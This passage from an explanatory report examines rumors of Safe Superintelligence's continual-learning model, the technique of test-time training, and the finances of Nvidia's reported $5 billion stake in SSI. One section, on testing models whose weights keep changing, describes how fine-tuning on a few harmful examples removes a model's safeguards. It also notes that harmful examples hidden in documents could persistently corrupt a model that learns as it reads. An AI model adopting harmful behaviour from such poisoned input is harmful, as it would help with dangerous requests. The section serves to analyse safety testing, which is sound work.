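Casado does not appear to have said publicly which model he meant. The best candidate is Atlas, from World Labs, a company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced the model on 1 September, a week after his post. Atlas works with text, images, video and 3D scenes. It can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs, or generate up to a minute of video that follows a chosen camera path.

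Casado also had a closer connection to World Labs than to SSI. *What's In a World?* (Casado and Wang, 2024) announced Andreessen Horowitz's investment in the company, and he could easily have regarded its new model as the release of the year. But no report links his post to Atlas, so the only evidence that he meant it is the dates and his connection to the company. If he did mean Atlas, his post is not evidence about SSI, and the August story is supported only by Baker's remark and some anonymous rumors.

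Someone replying to Casado guessed that the model was "Ox Alpha", an anonymous model that was doing well on coding tests. According to Build Fast with AI (2026), a vendor's blog, Ox Alpha had much in common with the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai. People were already discussing Ox Alpha on 22 and 23 August, so it is unlikely to be the model that Casado had only just gained access to.

### No launch, and the chance of a later one

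As of early December 2026, SSI does not appear to have released or announced a model, paper or demonstration. FutureSearch noted in the autumn that no launch had followed Baker's claim, and cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would publicly release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%. The estimate covers only what SSI itself makes public, so another leak would not count.

The number is low mainly because of SSI's 28 months of silence. It is above zero partly because Sutskever softened his position on the straight shot, telling Patel that even this plan would involve a gradual release. FutureSearch dates that interview to July 2026, but it took place in November 2025. SSI stayed silent for almost a year afterward, so the remark is weak evidence of an approaching launch.

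For the period to the end of 2028, FutureSearch gives these chances for the first thing SSI shows the public:

| First public result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nothing through 2028 | 42% |
| Research publication or demonstration | 30% |
| Hosted model or access for developers | 21% |
| Product for businesses | 4% |
| Product for consumers | 3% |

A technical report is the easiest thing SSI could publish, and it would let the company show progress without releasing a model. SSI could also publish a report alongside a model, so the categories overlap somewhat.

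The 8% and the 42% fit together in an odd way. When FutureSearch made the forecast, about two and a half months of 2026 remained. If SSI had the same 8% chance of breaking its silence in every later period of that length, the chance of silence through 2028 would be

0.92^10.6 ≈ 41%

The two forecasts therefore imply a nearly constant chance of about 3% a month. Yet FutureSearch also argues that a lab that has just bought ten times the compute is usually starting something, and that SSI is more likely to publish in 2027 than never. If the chance rises once SSI has trained something on its new computer, either the 8% or the 42% is too high. At 3% a month, SSI's chance in early December of publishing anything before the end of the year was only about 3%.

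### How a model can learn while it reads

The technique in the rumors is real, and other groups have published a good deal about it. An ordinary model's weights stop changing when its developer finishes training. Under test-time training, the model reads a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted that text, and adjusts some weights so that it would have predicted it better:

W′ = W − η∇L(W; x)

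Here W stands for the weights before the update and W′ for the weights after it. The text is x, and L is the size of the prediction error. The gradient, ∇L, shows how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size.

Suppose a network has a single weight, W = 2, its output is that weight, and the target output for the new text is 3. If the error is (W − 3)², it starts at 1 and its gradient is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−2) = 2.2, and the error falls to 0.64. Training a real model adjusts millions or billions of weights at once in the same way, then moves on to the next stretch of text.

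The usual way to give a model new information is to put it in a long context window, which does not change the model's weights. The model keeps the text in temporary memory and uses it when producing each new word. It can use the information very well during the conversation, but loses it afterward unless the software saves the text and supplies it again.

A standard transformer also needs more computation for each new token as the text grows, because it compares that token with all the earlier ones. At the 128,000th token, a model that learns while reading could look back at only the last 8,000 and rely on its updated weights for the rest. This avoids most of the comparisons but loses precision, because the model retains the gist of the earlier text better than the details.

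Some systems that change their weights while working restore the original weights after each document or problem, so the model never builds up experience. Continual learning in Sutskever's sense requires the model to keep the changes, which is much harder. The rumors did not clearly distinguish the two approaches. Globes described weights that change while a model reads a document, which a system can do without keeping the changes.

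### Why new learning can erase old knowledge

The one-weight network also shows how catastrophic forgetting happens. If an earlier lesson needed an output of 2, the error on that lesson was 0 before the update and is 0.04 after one step. When the weight reaches 3, the network has learned the new lesson perfectly but has an error of 1 on the old one. Nothing in the formula prevents this, because L measures only the error on the new text.

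A large network has far more room for both lessons, but the same weights still help store many different facts and skills. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, contrasts this with the brain. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory does not automatically overwrite the others. The neocortex works more like an artificial network. People also forget, but usually gradually.

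Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, by penalizing large changes, or by letting only a few weights change. Training on old examples takes extra computing, and the other two methods limit how much the model can learn. 机器之心 describes this as a choice between updating too cautiously, so that the model learns little, and too aggressively, so that its existing abilities become unpredictable.

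### What published methods have achieved

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) came close to what the August posts described. Its model could look back at only a limited stretch of recent text, but it updated part of its network as it read. At 3 billion parameters, it benefited from longer texts as much as a standard transformer did and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. To preserve what the model had already learned, the researchers updated weights only in the last quarter of its layers and added a second set of weights there that stayed fixed.

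The standard transformer was far better at finding one specific detail in a long text, as expected from the loss of precision. Initial training also took 3.4 times as long as usual on short texts. Some of the researchers worked at Nvidia, so the company already knew the technique when it invested in SSI.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Without seeing the passage again, it answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

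*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) measured how bad such forgetting can be. After a model learned new facts in the ordinary way, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. The researchers then tried changing only a small number of memory slots that the new facts used heavily and other knowledge used little. The model learned as many new facts, but its score on the general questions fell by only 11%. An 11% loss would still be serious if it recurred with every batch of new facts.

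In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) used test-time training for a different purpose, to find one excellent solution to each problem. Their model practiced on one hard problem at a time, using reinforcement learning, and it did not matter whether it got worse at everything else. Among other results, it wrote GPU programs that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

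These results make it plausible that a well-funded lab had made progress by August 2026. They do not include a model that learns from many users for months and keeps its old abilities, which is what the more excited posts implied. A lab could do everything Tandon and colleagues did without getting any closer to Sutskever's fast learner, because the method still needs an enormous amount of text in initial training.

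### Testing a model that keeps changing

Before releasing a model, an AI company usually tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether it could help with something like a cyberattack. The results apply to the weights tested, so if the weights change after release, customers are using a version the tests didn't cover.

Small amounts of training can undo a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. Someone could hide harmful examples in a document that a continually learning model reads, and the damage might last long after the conversation.

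Globes cited experts who thought SSI's model should be safer because it could learn without losing its restraints. They had no published evidence for this. Globes wrote that it was not at all certain that SSI had built a safer model.

The problem is manageable if the system restores its original weights after every conversation. A company can then test the starting weights together with the update rule on many documents, including malicious ones. It can't try every possible document, but tests of ordinary models have the same limitation, because an ordinary model's behavior also depends on its input.

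Permanent changes are much harder to test. After a year, a model's behavior may depend on millions of documents and the order in which it read them. If 1,000 customers each have a copy that learns on the job, the company soon has 1,000 different models. It could retest each copy regularly and restore an earlier version when one fails, but the customer would then lose whatever the copy had learned since that version was saved. The company would also have to choose between paying for frequent tests and leaving long gaps in which a copy could change unnoticed.

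### Whether efficient learners would need fewer chips

Baker argued that models that learn efficiently would sharply cut demand for training chips. If he is right, Nvidia has funded research that could shrink its own market. AI companies buy so many chips partly because their models need a vast number of examples to learn. If a new method needed only a tenth of the computing, a company could train an equally good model on a tenth of the chips. Globes likewise suggested that such a method would reduce the number of processors the AI giants have to buy, as well as the advantage of scale.

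How much it would shrink depends first on the share of computing that goes to research and training rather than to running finished models. Patel's figure for OpenAI implies that this share is about a third, while in Larsen and Dean's example it is 64%.

Test-time training would also increase the computing needed to run a model. As a rule of thumb, a network needs about two operations per weight to read a token and four more per weight to learn from it. If it updates only a quarter of its weights, the total rises from two to three, or by 50%. The table shows total demand if research and training need a tenth as much computing and companies don't use the freed capacity for more ambitious work.

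| How a company uses its compute | Demand after the tenfold saving | Demand if running models also costs 50% more |
|---|---|---|
| One third research and training, the rest running models | 70% of before | 103% of before |
| 64% research and training, 19% running models, 17% other | 42% of before | 52% of before |

Baker's argument therefore works quite well for a company that uses most of its compute for research, but may fail entirely for one that mostly serves customers. The 50% figure is on the high side, because a model doesn't have to learn from every word it processes, and on long texts it would save some of the computation needed to look back at earlier words.

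The assumption that companies would attempt nothing more ambitious is the weakest part of the argument. When something gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it. If a method makes learning k times as efficient, the number of chips needed changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1)

where ε (the elasticity of demand) measures how strongly buyers respond to the lower cost. For a tenfold gain, an ε of 0.5 cuts the number of chips by about 68%, while an ε of 1.5 raises it to 3.2 times the old level. At exactly 1, nothing changes.

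Recent history suggests that ε has been above 1. Algorithms have improved rapidly, yet OpenAI expected to triple its spending on compute in 2026. OpenAI also had more customers and more money to spend, so the increase may not be due to better algorithms alone. A sudden tenfold gain could still leave companies with too many chips for a year or two, even if they eventually used them all.

SSI's plans also count against the strongest version of Baker's argument, because a lab whose method needed very little computing would have no reason to bet heavily on a large Nvidia computer. SSI's method could learn more from each example and still need a lot of computing per example, as Sutskever suggested might be true of human neurons.

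But Baker has also said, in an interview transcribed by CEOInterviews, that open-source models shift profits from the companies that make models to those that supply the infrastructure. He was talking about cheap models, many of them Chinese, that anyone can download. If efficient learning also made good models cheap and common, Nvidia would benefit by the same reasoning, provided that people used the models enough to make up for the chips saved in training.

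Nvidia's stake in SSI would give it only limited protection if chip demand fell. If SSI became worth $3 trillion and Nvidia owned 5% of it, the stake would be worth $150 billion. Nvidia's profit was running at about $239 billion a year in mid-2026, so a 30% drop would cost it about $72 billion a year, and the stake would cover about two years of lost profit.

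## Nvidia's 2026 investments in companies that use its chips

Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment in SSI is about as much as the $4.95 billion it spent on shares of all other companies combined in the nine months to October 2025. In the same nine months of 2026, it spent $58.1 billion, according to Osmonbekov.

*Nvidia almighty* (Mills, 2026) cites a far larger total from PitchBook, which counts more than $750 billion in AI investments, financing deals and partnerships that involve Nvidia. Much of that money is other companies', so Nvidia's own accounts are a better guide to how its SSI investment compares with its others.

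### From $7 billion to $99 billion in a year

Nvidia's equity investments were worth $2.2 billion in July 2024 and about $7 billion in July 2025, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*. On 26 July 2026 they were worth $99 billion, roughly half in listed companies and half in private ones.

Nvidia's holdings grew by about $59 billion in the six months to 26 July, and about 40% of that increase came from rising prices. Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion and recorded net gains of $23.7 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). The best-known gain is on its stake in the chipmaker Intel. Nvidia paid $5 billion for that stake, the same sum it is reported to be investing in SSI, and by 30 June it was worth $30 billion.

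The October total of $109.7 billion adds up two lines of the balance sheet. The July total of $99 billion also includes $5 billion of listed shares that Nvidia had agreed not to sell for some time and recorded elsewhere, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. The table uses Webindia123's October breakdown to put both quarters on the same basis.

| Billions of dollars | 26 July 2026 | 25 October 2026 |
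|---|---|---|
| Marketable shares, in listed companies | 42.8 | 44.2 |
| Non-marketable securities, mostly in private companies | 51.2 | 65.5 |
| Total of these two lines | 93.9 | 109.7 |
| Shares bought during the quarter | 15.8 | 15.7 |

Nvidia's holdings therefore rose by $15.8 billion in the October quarter, and not by the almost $11 billion that the two headline totals suggest.

### Looking for SSI in the October quarter

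Nvidia's July quarter ended the day before the SSI announcement, so the $99 billion does not include the $5 billion for SSI unless Nvidia paid before announcing the deal. If it paid soon afterward, the payment is in the October quarter's figures.

The $15.7 billion Nvidia spent on shares in that quarter could have included a $5 billion payment to SSI, which would be about a third of the total. Nearly all of the spending seems to have gone to private companies, because Nvidia's non-marketable securities, which would include a stake in SSI, grew by $14.4 billion despite a $1 billion loss on such holdings.

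But Nvidia already had to make $18 billion of other investments by January 2027, and payments on those could explain the whole $15.7 billion. The October totals therefore don't show whether Nvidia had paid SSI in full, in part or not at all.

Nvidia doesn't name SSI in the note on commitments in its July accounts. It does describe the guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus, which it signed in August, after the quarter had ended. Those guarantees are worth up to 21 times as much as the SSI investment, so it isn't surprising that Nvidia left SSI out.

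According to the same note, another $7 billion of Nvidia's investment commitments falls due between early 2027 and early 2030, so Nvidia pays for some of its stakes over several years. It could be doing the same with SSI.

### Deals with AI labs and cloud companies

Dina reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts the company had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced AI models. The largest commitment was $30 billion to OpenAI, part of a $110 billion funding round. The table compares the main deals with AI developers and includes two cloud companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, which buy Nvidia's GPUs and rent them out.

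| Company | Date | Sum promised | Sum paid | Hardware | Product at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Not disclosed | Up to 1 gigawatt at first | Yes |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | $30 billion | Not disclosed; not all by 26 April | At least 10 gigawatts, announced in 2025 | Yes |
| Thinking Machines Lab | March 2026 (hardware); investment in talks in the autumn | About $2.5–3 billion, if the round closes | Not disclosed | At least 1 gigawatt | Yes |
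| SSI | July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Not disclosed | Access to Vera Rubin, no amount given | No |
| Meta | October 2026 | $3 billion | Not disclosed | More Vera Rubin and other equipment | Yes |
| CoreWeave | January 2026 | $2 billion | $2 billion | Buys GPUs to rent out | Yes |
| Nebius | March 2026 | $2 billion | $2 billion | Buys GPUs to rent out | Yes |

OpenAI's 10-gigawatt project, which Converge Digest lists among Nvidia's large projects of 2025, came before the $30 billion investment, and the two may not be part of the same contract. The amount listed for Thinking Machines is half of the round the company was still negotiating in early November, because The Next Web expected Nvidia to provide half.

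Nvidia spent $26.6 billion on shares in all companies combined in the quarter to 26 April, so it must have paid OpenAI at least part of the $30 billion later. If Nvidia treats the labs it invests in alike, SSI may also be getting its $5 billion in parts.

Nvidia kept investing in its customers after SSI. It agreed to buy $3 billion of shares in Meta's stock offering, and Meta committed to using more of Nvidia's equipment. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026) reported the deal on 27 October, two days after the quarter closed, so the October totals probably don't include it.

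SSI is the only company in the table that had nothing to sell. The others could pay for at least some of their hardware out of sales.

### How much $5 billion is to Nvidia and to SSI

NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the July quarter, so $5 billion was about five days' sales. It was about four days' sales in the October quarter, when NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion. If Nvidia paid the whole sum by 25 October, SSI accounts for about 9% of what it spent on shares in the nine months to that date. The stake would also make up about 5% of Nvidia's equity investments and, if Kress included it in her figure for frontier labs, a tenth of that money. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is six times as large.

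Nvidia's $5 billion is more than 60% of all the money SSI is known to have raised. If Nvidia withdrew before paying, SSI would have to find other funding for its tenfold increase in compute.

In the July quarter, Nvidia's business generated $21.3 billion after capital spending, but the company spent $41.6 billion on its own shares, dividends and other companies' shares. It also raised almost $25 billion by issuing bonds. The SSI investment is small for Nvidia, but the company could have returned that money to its shareholders or borrowed less.

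SSI may need another large investment within a few years, and it can't count on Nvidia to pay for its next computer as well. On the November earnings call, Kress, who was then also interim chief executive, called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority," Osmonbekov reports. She also wanted to help suppliers that needed capital to expand. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, expected her to continue Jensen Huang's investment strategy with a little more caution. She led the company only briefly, but as finance chief she still has a say in such deals.

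SSI also looks expensive for the amount of hardware it is likely to use. Dividing each investment by the computing capacity in the table gives about $3 billion per gigawatt for OpenAI, $2.5 billion to $3 billion for Thinking Machines and up to $10 billion for Anthropic. If SSI started with 20 to 70 megawatts, as FutureSearch guesses, a tenfold increase would add 180 to 630 megawatts. Nvidia's investment would then be $8 billion to $28 billion per added gigawatt, even if every new chip is Nvidia's.

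The comparison is crude because Nvidia gets shares for its money, the commitments run over different periods, and any of these labs could later buy much more. But it suggests that the hardware SSI will use in the next year is only part of what Nvidia wanted.

### Keeping labs on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia has not explained why it chose SSI. In its July report, it said it invests to "enhance our growth opportunities, cultivate our ecosystem, and strengthen our competitive position." These reasons would fit almost any purchase, so the evidence for each motive has to come from Nvidia's circumstances and its other deals.

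Nvidia's best-supported motive is to keep AI labs from settling on other companies' chips. Both SSI and Anthropic were already using rivals' hardware when Nvidia offered them money.

Nvidia's largest customers are also becoming its competitors. Mills notes that OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all developing their own chips, and OpenAI claims that its chip, Jalapeño, beats Nvidia's hardware on some tasks. In the July quarter, Nvidia's "hyperscale" category, which covers the biggest cloud and internet companies, brought in $48.7 billion of its $89 billion in data center revenue. The rest came from smaller cloud companies, AI companies, industry and governments, and grew faster, by 138% in a year compared with 102% for hyperscale.

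Nvidia therefore has good reason to want more large customers that can't design their own chips. A lab with a few dozen employees is very unlikely to try. Nvidia also estimated that one "AI research and deployment company," presumably OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services. More labs would make Nvidia less dependent on that company.

SSI would add little to Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If SSI spent its whole $5 billion on these systems, the purchase would equal 25% of Vera Rubin sales in that quarter.

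SSI's choice of chip could matter more if its method works, because other labs would want to copy the method and would probably start with the chip on which it already ran well. If SSI had spent years tuning the method for TPUs, Google would have had a head start in selling computers for it. Nvidia improves its chances of being the default choice by moving SSI to its chips before the first large training run.

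The lack of any known exclusivity is the weak point of Nvidia's investment in SSI, since Nvidia did obtain exclusivity for OpenAI's Ohio campus. If Nvidia invested to get SSI off Google's chips, it seems to be relying on SSI to prefer Nvidia's.

### Learning early what new methods need

Nvidia's promise to work with SSI on future computing platforms suggests that it also invested to learn from SSI. Nvidia's partnership with Anthropic covered design and engineering too (Fortune, 2025), but Anthropic's models are much like those of other large labs. SSI says it is doing something different, so Nvidia might learn things from it that it couldn't learn from its other customers.

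Such knowledge is valuable because Nvidia buys parts years ahead and is in effect deciding now how much memory computers will have in 2028. In one quarter, it raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion, mostly for memory and manufacturing. About $175 billion of that falls in the two financial years that end in January 2029.

A new way of learning could easily upset those plans. Today a data center can keep one copy of a model's weights in memory and use it to serve many customers at once. If a model kept learning after release and each customer's copy stored its own changes, the data center would have to hold many sets of weights and would need much more memory for the same amount of arithmetic. A lab that tested such a method at large scale would discover this well before Nvidia's other customers placed their orders.

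Nvidia could also learn a lot without SSI. It spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the July quarter, so $5 billion would fund about nine weeks of that work. It trains its own AI models, including the Nemotron family, and has committed $29 billion to renting cloud computers, partly for that training. Paying SSI $5 billion for technical advice alone would make little sense, but the money also bought shares, which may keep or increase their value.

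SSI has a reason to be careful about what it tells Nvidia, though, because Nvidia also builds its own models. Mills describes Nvidia as increasingly a competitor of the labs it supplies and funds. What SSI tells Nvidia's chip designers could also help Nvidia's model builders, unless the contract forbids sharing it. SSI may therefore describe the calculations its method needs without explaining why the method works. Nvidia could design a chip from that description, but it would learn little about whether SSI is likely to succeed.

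### Financial return

Huang told CNBC in August 2026 that Nvidia's investments would produce "tremendous returns" and that "the risk is low." In the first half of that year, gains on shares made up about 17% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit, which supports his claim about returns. Its $25 billion paper profit on Intel alone would cover the loss of five investments as large as the one in SSI.

But Intel was an established company with factories, customers and a share price, and SSI has none of these. Nvidia's net gain on shares also fell to $1.8 billion in the October quarter, after the $1 billion loss on private holdings. Huang's claim of low risk may be fair for the whole portfolio, since Nvidia can afford some failures, but it is hard to apply to SSI alone.

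To match Nvidia's return on Intel, its $5 billion investment in SSI would have to grow to $30 billion. SSI would then have to be worth about $222 billion if Nvidia bought 13.5% of the company, or about $630 billion if it bought 4.8%. Either figure would be higher if later share sales diluted Nvidia's stake. Both are well below OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, so a sixfold gain is possible if SSI becomes a leading lab.

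Even a $25 billion profit would equal only about five weeks of Nvidia's earnings at the October rate. The stake would make a lasting difference to Nvidia's finances only if SSI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Profit probably isn't why Nvidia wanted the deal, though the hope of it makes the deal easier to justify to shareholders.

Nvidia's accounts may not show for years how the investment is doing. The company generally records a stake in a private company at the price it paid, and changes that value when there is a new price, usually from another sale of shares, or when the stake has clearly lost value. If SSI raises no more money and doesn't visibly fail, the stake could stay on Nvidia's books at $5 billion regardless of how SSI's research is going.

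### Insurance against a change of method

In Nvidia's August results announcement, Huang said that one lab had driven the AI buildout a year earlier, and that there was now "a golden age of new AI labs and startups." He was talking about demand for chips, but stakes in several labs also protect Nvidia if the leading approach changes. If SSI's way of learning overtakes today's language models, Nvidia will own part of the company that benefits.

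Nvidia's shares in SSI offer limited protection against a serious fall in chip profits, because even a hugely successful SSI would make up for only a couple of years of the lost profits. An early warning from SSI of such a fall could be worth more, because some of Nvidia's supply agreements allow it to cancel, reschedule or adjust purchases before it places firm orders. If the warning let Nvidia avoid 2% of its $279 billion in supply commitments, it would save $5.6 billion, more than it invested in SSI.

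The investment's value as insurance depends on Nvidia continuing to see SSI's results, and the companies haven't said that SSI must report its progress. The investment is much better insurance if Nvidia has a board seat or a contractual right to information.

The stake also does not protect Nvidia from a general slump in AI. Kisner told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed," because a fall in AI spending would hurt both its chip sales and the value of its shares in other companies. SSI might gain if its method made those of other labs obsolete, but it has no revenue, so it would be among the first to suffer if investors lost interest in AI altogether.

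## Whether Nvidia is paying for its own sales

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. This isn't improper in itself. For about a century, carmakers have lent people money to buy their cars, and most borrowers repay the loans from their wages. SSI has no comparable income, so if it spends Nvidia's $5 billion on the "big NVIDIA computer" that Sutskever wants, Nvidia will have supplied both the computer and the money to pay for it.

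### How the money could come back

SSI could order Vera Rubin systems directly from Nvidia, but a lab with a few dozen employees would more likely rent them from a cloud company. The cloud company pays a server maker for the finished machines, and the server maker pays Nvidia for the chips.

Anthropic made a similar deal in 2025. Goldman (2025, *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts trillions in AI infrastructure spending*) reported that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which runs partly on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and Microsoft had together promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so at least half of the $30 billion had to come from its customers or other investors. SSI has no customers, and Nvidia's $5 billion is most of what investors are known to have given it.

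If SSI rents its computers, a cloud company buys them at the start and collects rent for years, so Nvidia could record its sale long before SSI has paid for the machines. The cloud company may borrow to buy them, and lenders would be more willing to lend if SSI had Nvidia's $5 billion in the bank. Nvidia's investment can therefore lead to a sale before SSI has spent much of the money.

### The investment and the sale in Nvidia's accounts

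Nvidia accounts for the investment and the sale separately. When it buys SSI's shares, it exchanges one asset (cash) for another (shares), so its profit doesn't change. When it sells a computer, it records the price as revenue and the production cost as an expense, and the difference adds to profit. On the cash flow statement, share purchases appear under investing and sales under operations.

An investor who looks only at revenue and profit will therefore see the sale but not the payment that made it possible. Nvidia's totals for share purchases include the payment but don't show how much each customer received.

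US accounting rules limit how much a company can raise its reported revenue by paying for its own sales. If a supplier pays a customer more for something than it is worth, the supplier has to treat the excess as a discount on its own products. Suppose Nvidia paid $5 billion for SSI shares worth $4 billion, and SSI then bought $4 billion of Nvidia systems. SSI would in effect have paid $3 billion for the systems, so Nvidia should report $3 billion of revenue.

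That rule is hard to apply to SSI because nobody can easily check what its shares are worth, and no independent buyer is known to have paid the same price. It would be even harder to apply if SSI got Nvidia's chips through a cloud company. There is no evidence that Nvidia overpaid, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

If Nvidia had significant influence over SSI, it would have to use a different accounting method and record its share of SSI's losses. The rules presume significant influence at 20% of the votes, but a board seat can suggest it at a lower percentage. If Nvidia had such influence with a 13.5% stake and SSI lost $2 billion in a year, Nvidia's profit would fall by $270 million.

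### A hypothetical $4 billion of sales

Nvidia and SSI have not disclosed any terms on how SSI must spend the money, so this example is hypothetical. Nvidia invests $5 billion, of which $4 billion returns to Nvidia as sales and $1 billion goes to salaries, electricity and other suppliers. Nvidia's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, is 75%, in line with the "mid-70s" that Goldman reported. The systems Nvidia sells for $4 billion therefore cost it $1 billion to make.

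| Billions of dollars | Effect on cash | Effect on profit before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys SSI shares | −5 | 0 |
| Nvidia sells systems | +4 | +4 |
| Nvidia pays to make them | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | +3 |

Nvidia has spent $2 billion net and owns shares it bought for $5 billion. The 21% US federal tax on its $3 billion profit would raise the net cost to $2.63 billion.

The table also shows why critics distrust such deals: the reported profit depends on the value of the SSI shares. Nvidia reports $3 billion more profit but has $2 billion less cash, and the $5 billion difference is the value of those shares. If they become worthless, Nvidia will have to record a $5 billion loss, leaving a total loss of $2 billion, the same as in the cash column.

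Renting could raise or lower the $4 billion figure. It could lower it because some of SSI's rent would pay for buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit, or raise it because the cloud company has to buy computers that outlast the lease. At the middle of FutureSearch's price range, $4 billion rents about 107 megawatts of computing capacity for three years. The computers needed for that capacity would cost their owner roughly $5 billion, though not all of that would go to Nvidia.

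### If the chips would have sold anyway

The $2 billion figure assumes that Nvidia would not have made those sales without the investment. More generally,

net cost = investment − (gross margin × extra sales)

where extra sales are those that Nvidia would otherwise have missed. In the hypothetical case:

| Part of the $4 billion that is extra | Net cost of the stake before tax |
|---|---|
| All | $2 billion |
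| Half | $3.5 billion |
| A quarter | $4.25 billion |
| None | $5 billion |

If another customer would have bought every chip, the stake costs Nvidia the full $5 billion, because Nvidia would have earned the same $3 billion of gross profit from that customer and kept its cash.

A sale to SSI adds to Nvidia's total sales only if SSI would not have bought the chips without the investment and Nvidia could not have sold them to anyone else. The first condition probably holds for much of the money, because SSI did most of its research on Google's TPUs and could hardly have paid for a tenfold increase on its own.

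The second condition is more doubtful. Nvidia reported supply constraints in the summer, and other labs were already waiting for Vera Rubin. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Huang told cloud company chiefs at a meeting in October that he could give all their chips to Elon Musk, who wanted them. When customers are already waiting, an order from SSI delays someone else's and adds to Nvidia's total sales only if the queue eventually runs out.

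But according to the same reporting, Huang told his finance team that big cloud providers planned to use other companies' chips. Nvidia had already committed to buying more chip wafers and memory than it then needed. Huang may have exaggerated the shortage to the cloud chiefs because he was urging them to charge more. Or both remarks may be accurate for different periods, with shortages in 2026 and spare supply later.

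SSI plans to have its computers by mid-2027, when Vera Rubin will probably still be scarce. The true cost of the stake is therefore probably closer to $5 billion than $2 billion, though that is a guess.

Whether the investment creates sales matters for the argument about circular financing, because the two usual claims about such deals can't both be fully true. If the investment does create sales, they make the stake cheap, but Nvidia is paying for part of its own growth. If the chips would have sold anyway, the investment hasn't raised Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia has paid full price for a share of a very risky company.

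### What the sales reveal about demand

Investors and suppliers treat Nvidia's revenue as a measure of how much computing the world wants. *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) quotes Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, who said that when Nvidia helps startups finance their purchases, it becomes harder to tell how much they would buy without help. The analyst Daniel Newman had raised the same doubt with Goldman a year earlier, asking, "Is this demand real?"

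Sales of $4 billion to SSI, spread over a year, would be less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue at the October quarter's rate. Even if every dollar Nvidia spent on shares of all companies that quarter had come back as sales, it would account for only about 14% of the quarter's revenue, so most of Nvidia's sales must be paid for with other money.

Nvidia's support goes beyond buying shares, however. A startup that has raised money from Nvidia can often borrow more from others, and Nvidia also guarantees some customers' debts and leases. Osmonbekov reports that Kress put these guarantees at $118 billion on the November earnings call, nearly all of it for the Ohio campus that OpenAI will use. Mills adds that Huang had enlisted Wall Street firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The sales that depend on Nvidia's backing could therefore be much larger than the money it has paid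 out.

Nvidia's withdrawal would also affect companies it has never funded. Dina reports that deals that included Nvidia as an investor made up 27% of the value of all venture deals worldwide over the past year. If Nvidia stopped investing, many young companies would have trouble raising money and would order fewer chips. Other investors might also take Nvidia's exit as a sign to leave.

Kisner's warning that Nvidia is "double exposed" to a slump applies to SSI on a small scale. Suppose SSI has bought its first computer and plans to spend another $4 billion on Nvidia systems, but a slump puts SSI out of business first. A supplier with no stake in SSI would lose the $3 billion of gross profit it expected from those sales. Nvidia would also lose its $5 billion stake, for a total of $8 billion. Kisner told Osmonbekov that a cynic could say Nvidia is "generating their own demand," but he also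 thought Nvidia had enough cash flow to afford the investments.

### The Federal Reserve on circular financing

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, discussed the practice in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) gives the fullest account of that passage.

According to 樊, the Fed said that GPU makers often guarantee the chips' future value so that AI companies can borrow to buy them. The lender accepts the chips as collateral, which it can take if the borrower doesn't pay, and the chipmaker promises that they will still be worth a certain amount. If Nvidia guaranteed a value of $400 million after three years and the chips then sold for $250 million, it would owe the other $150 million.

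GPU designers and the largest cloud companies often buy shares in the same borrowers whose debt they support. The Fed identified this combination as circular financing. It concluded that a downturn could hurt these companies far more than would be expected from the debts on their balance sheets. A guarantee may cost them nothing while AI is booming, but they would have to pay when chip prices and new orders were both falling.

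Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that Nvidia and six other large technology companies had more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not count as debt, including leases that had not started, purchase contracts and guarantees. The Fed cautioned that these sums are not directly comparable with debt. Many are payments for services the companies will use, and many guarantees will probably never cost anything.

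Fed governor Michael Barr warned that such complexity can make a sell-off worse, because investors don't know who will bear the losses. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 market contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

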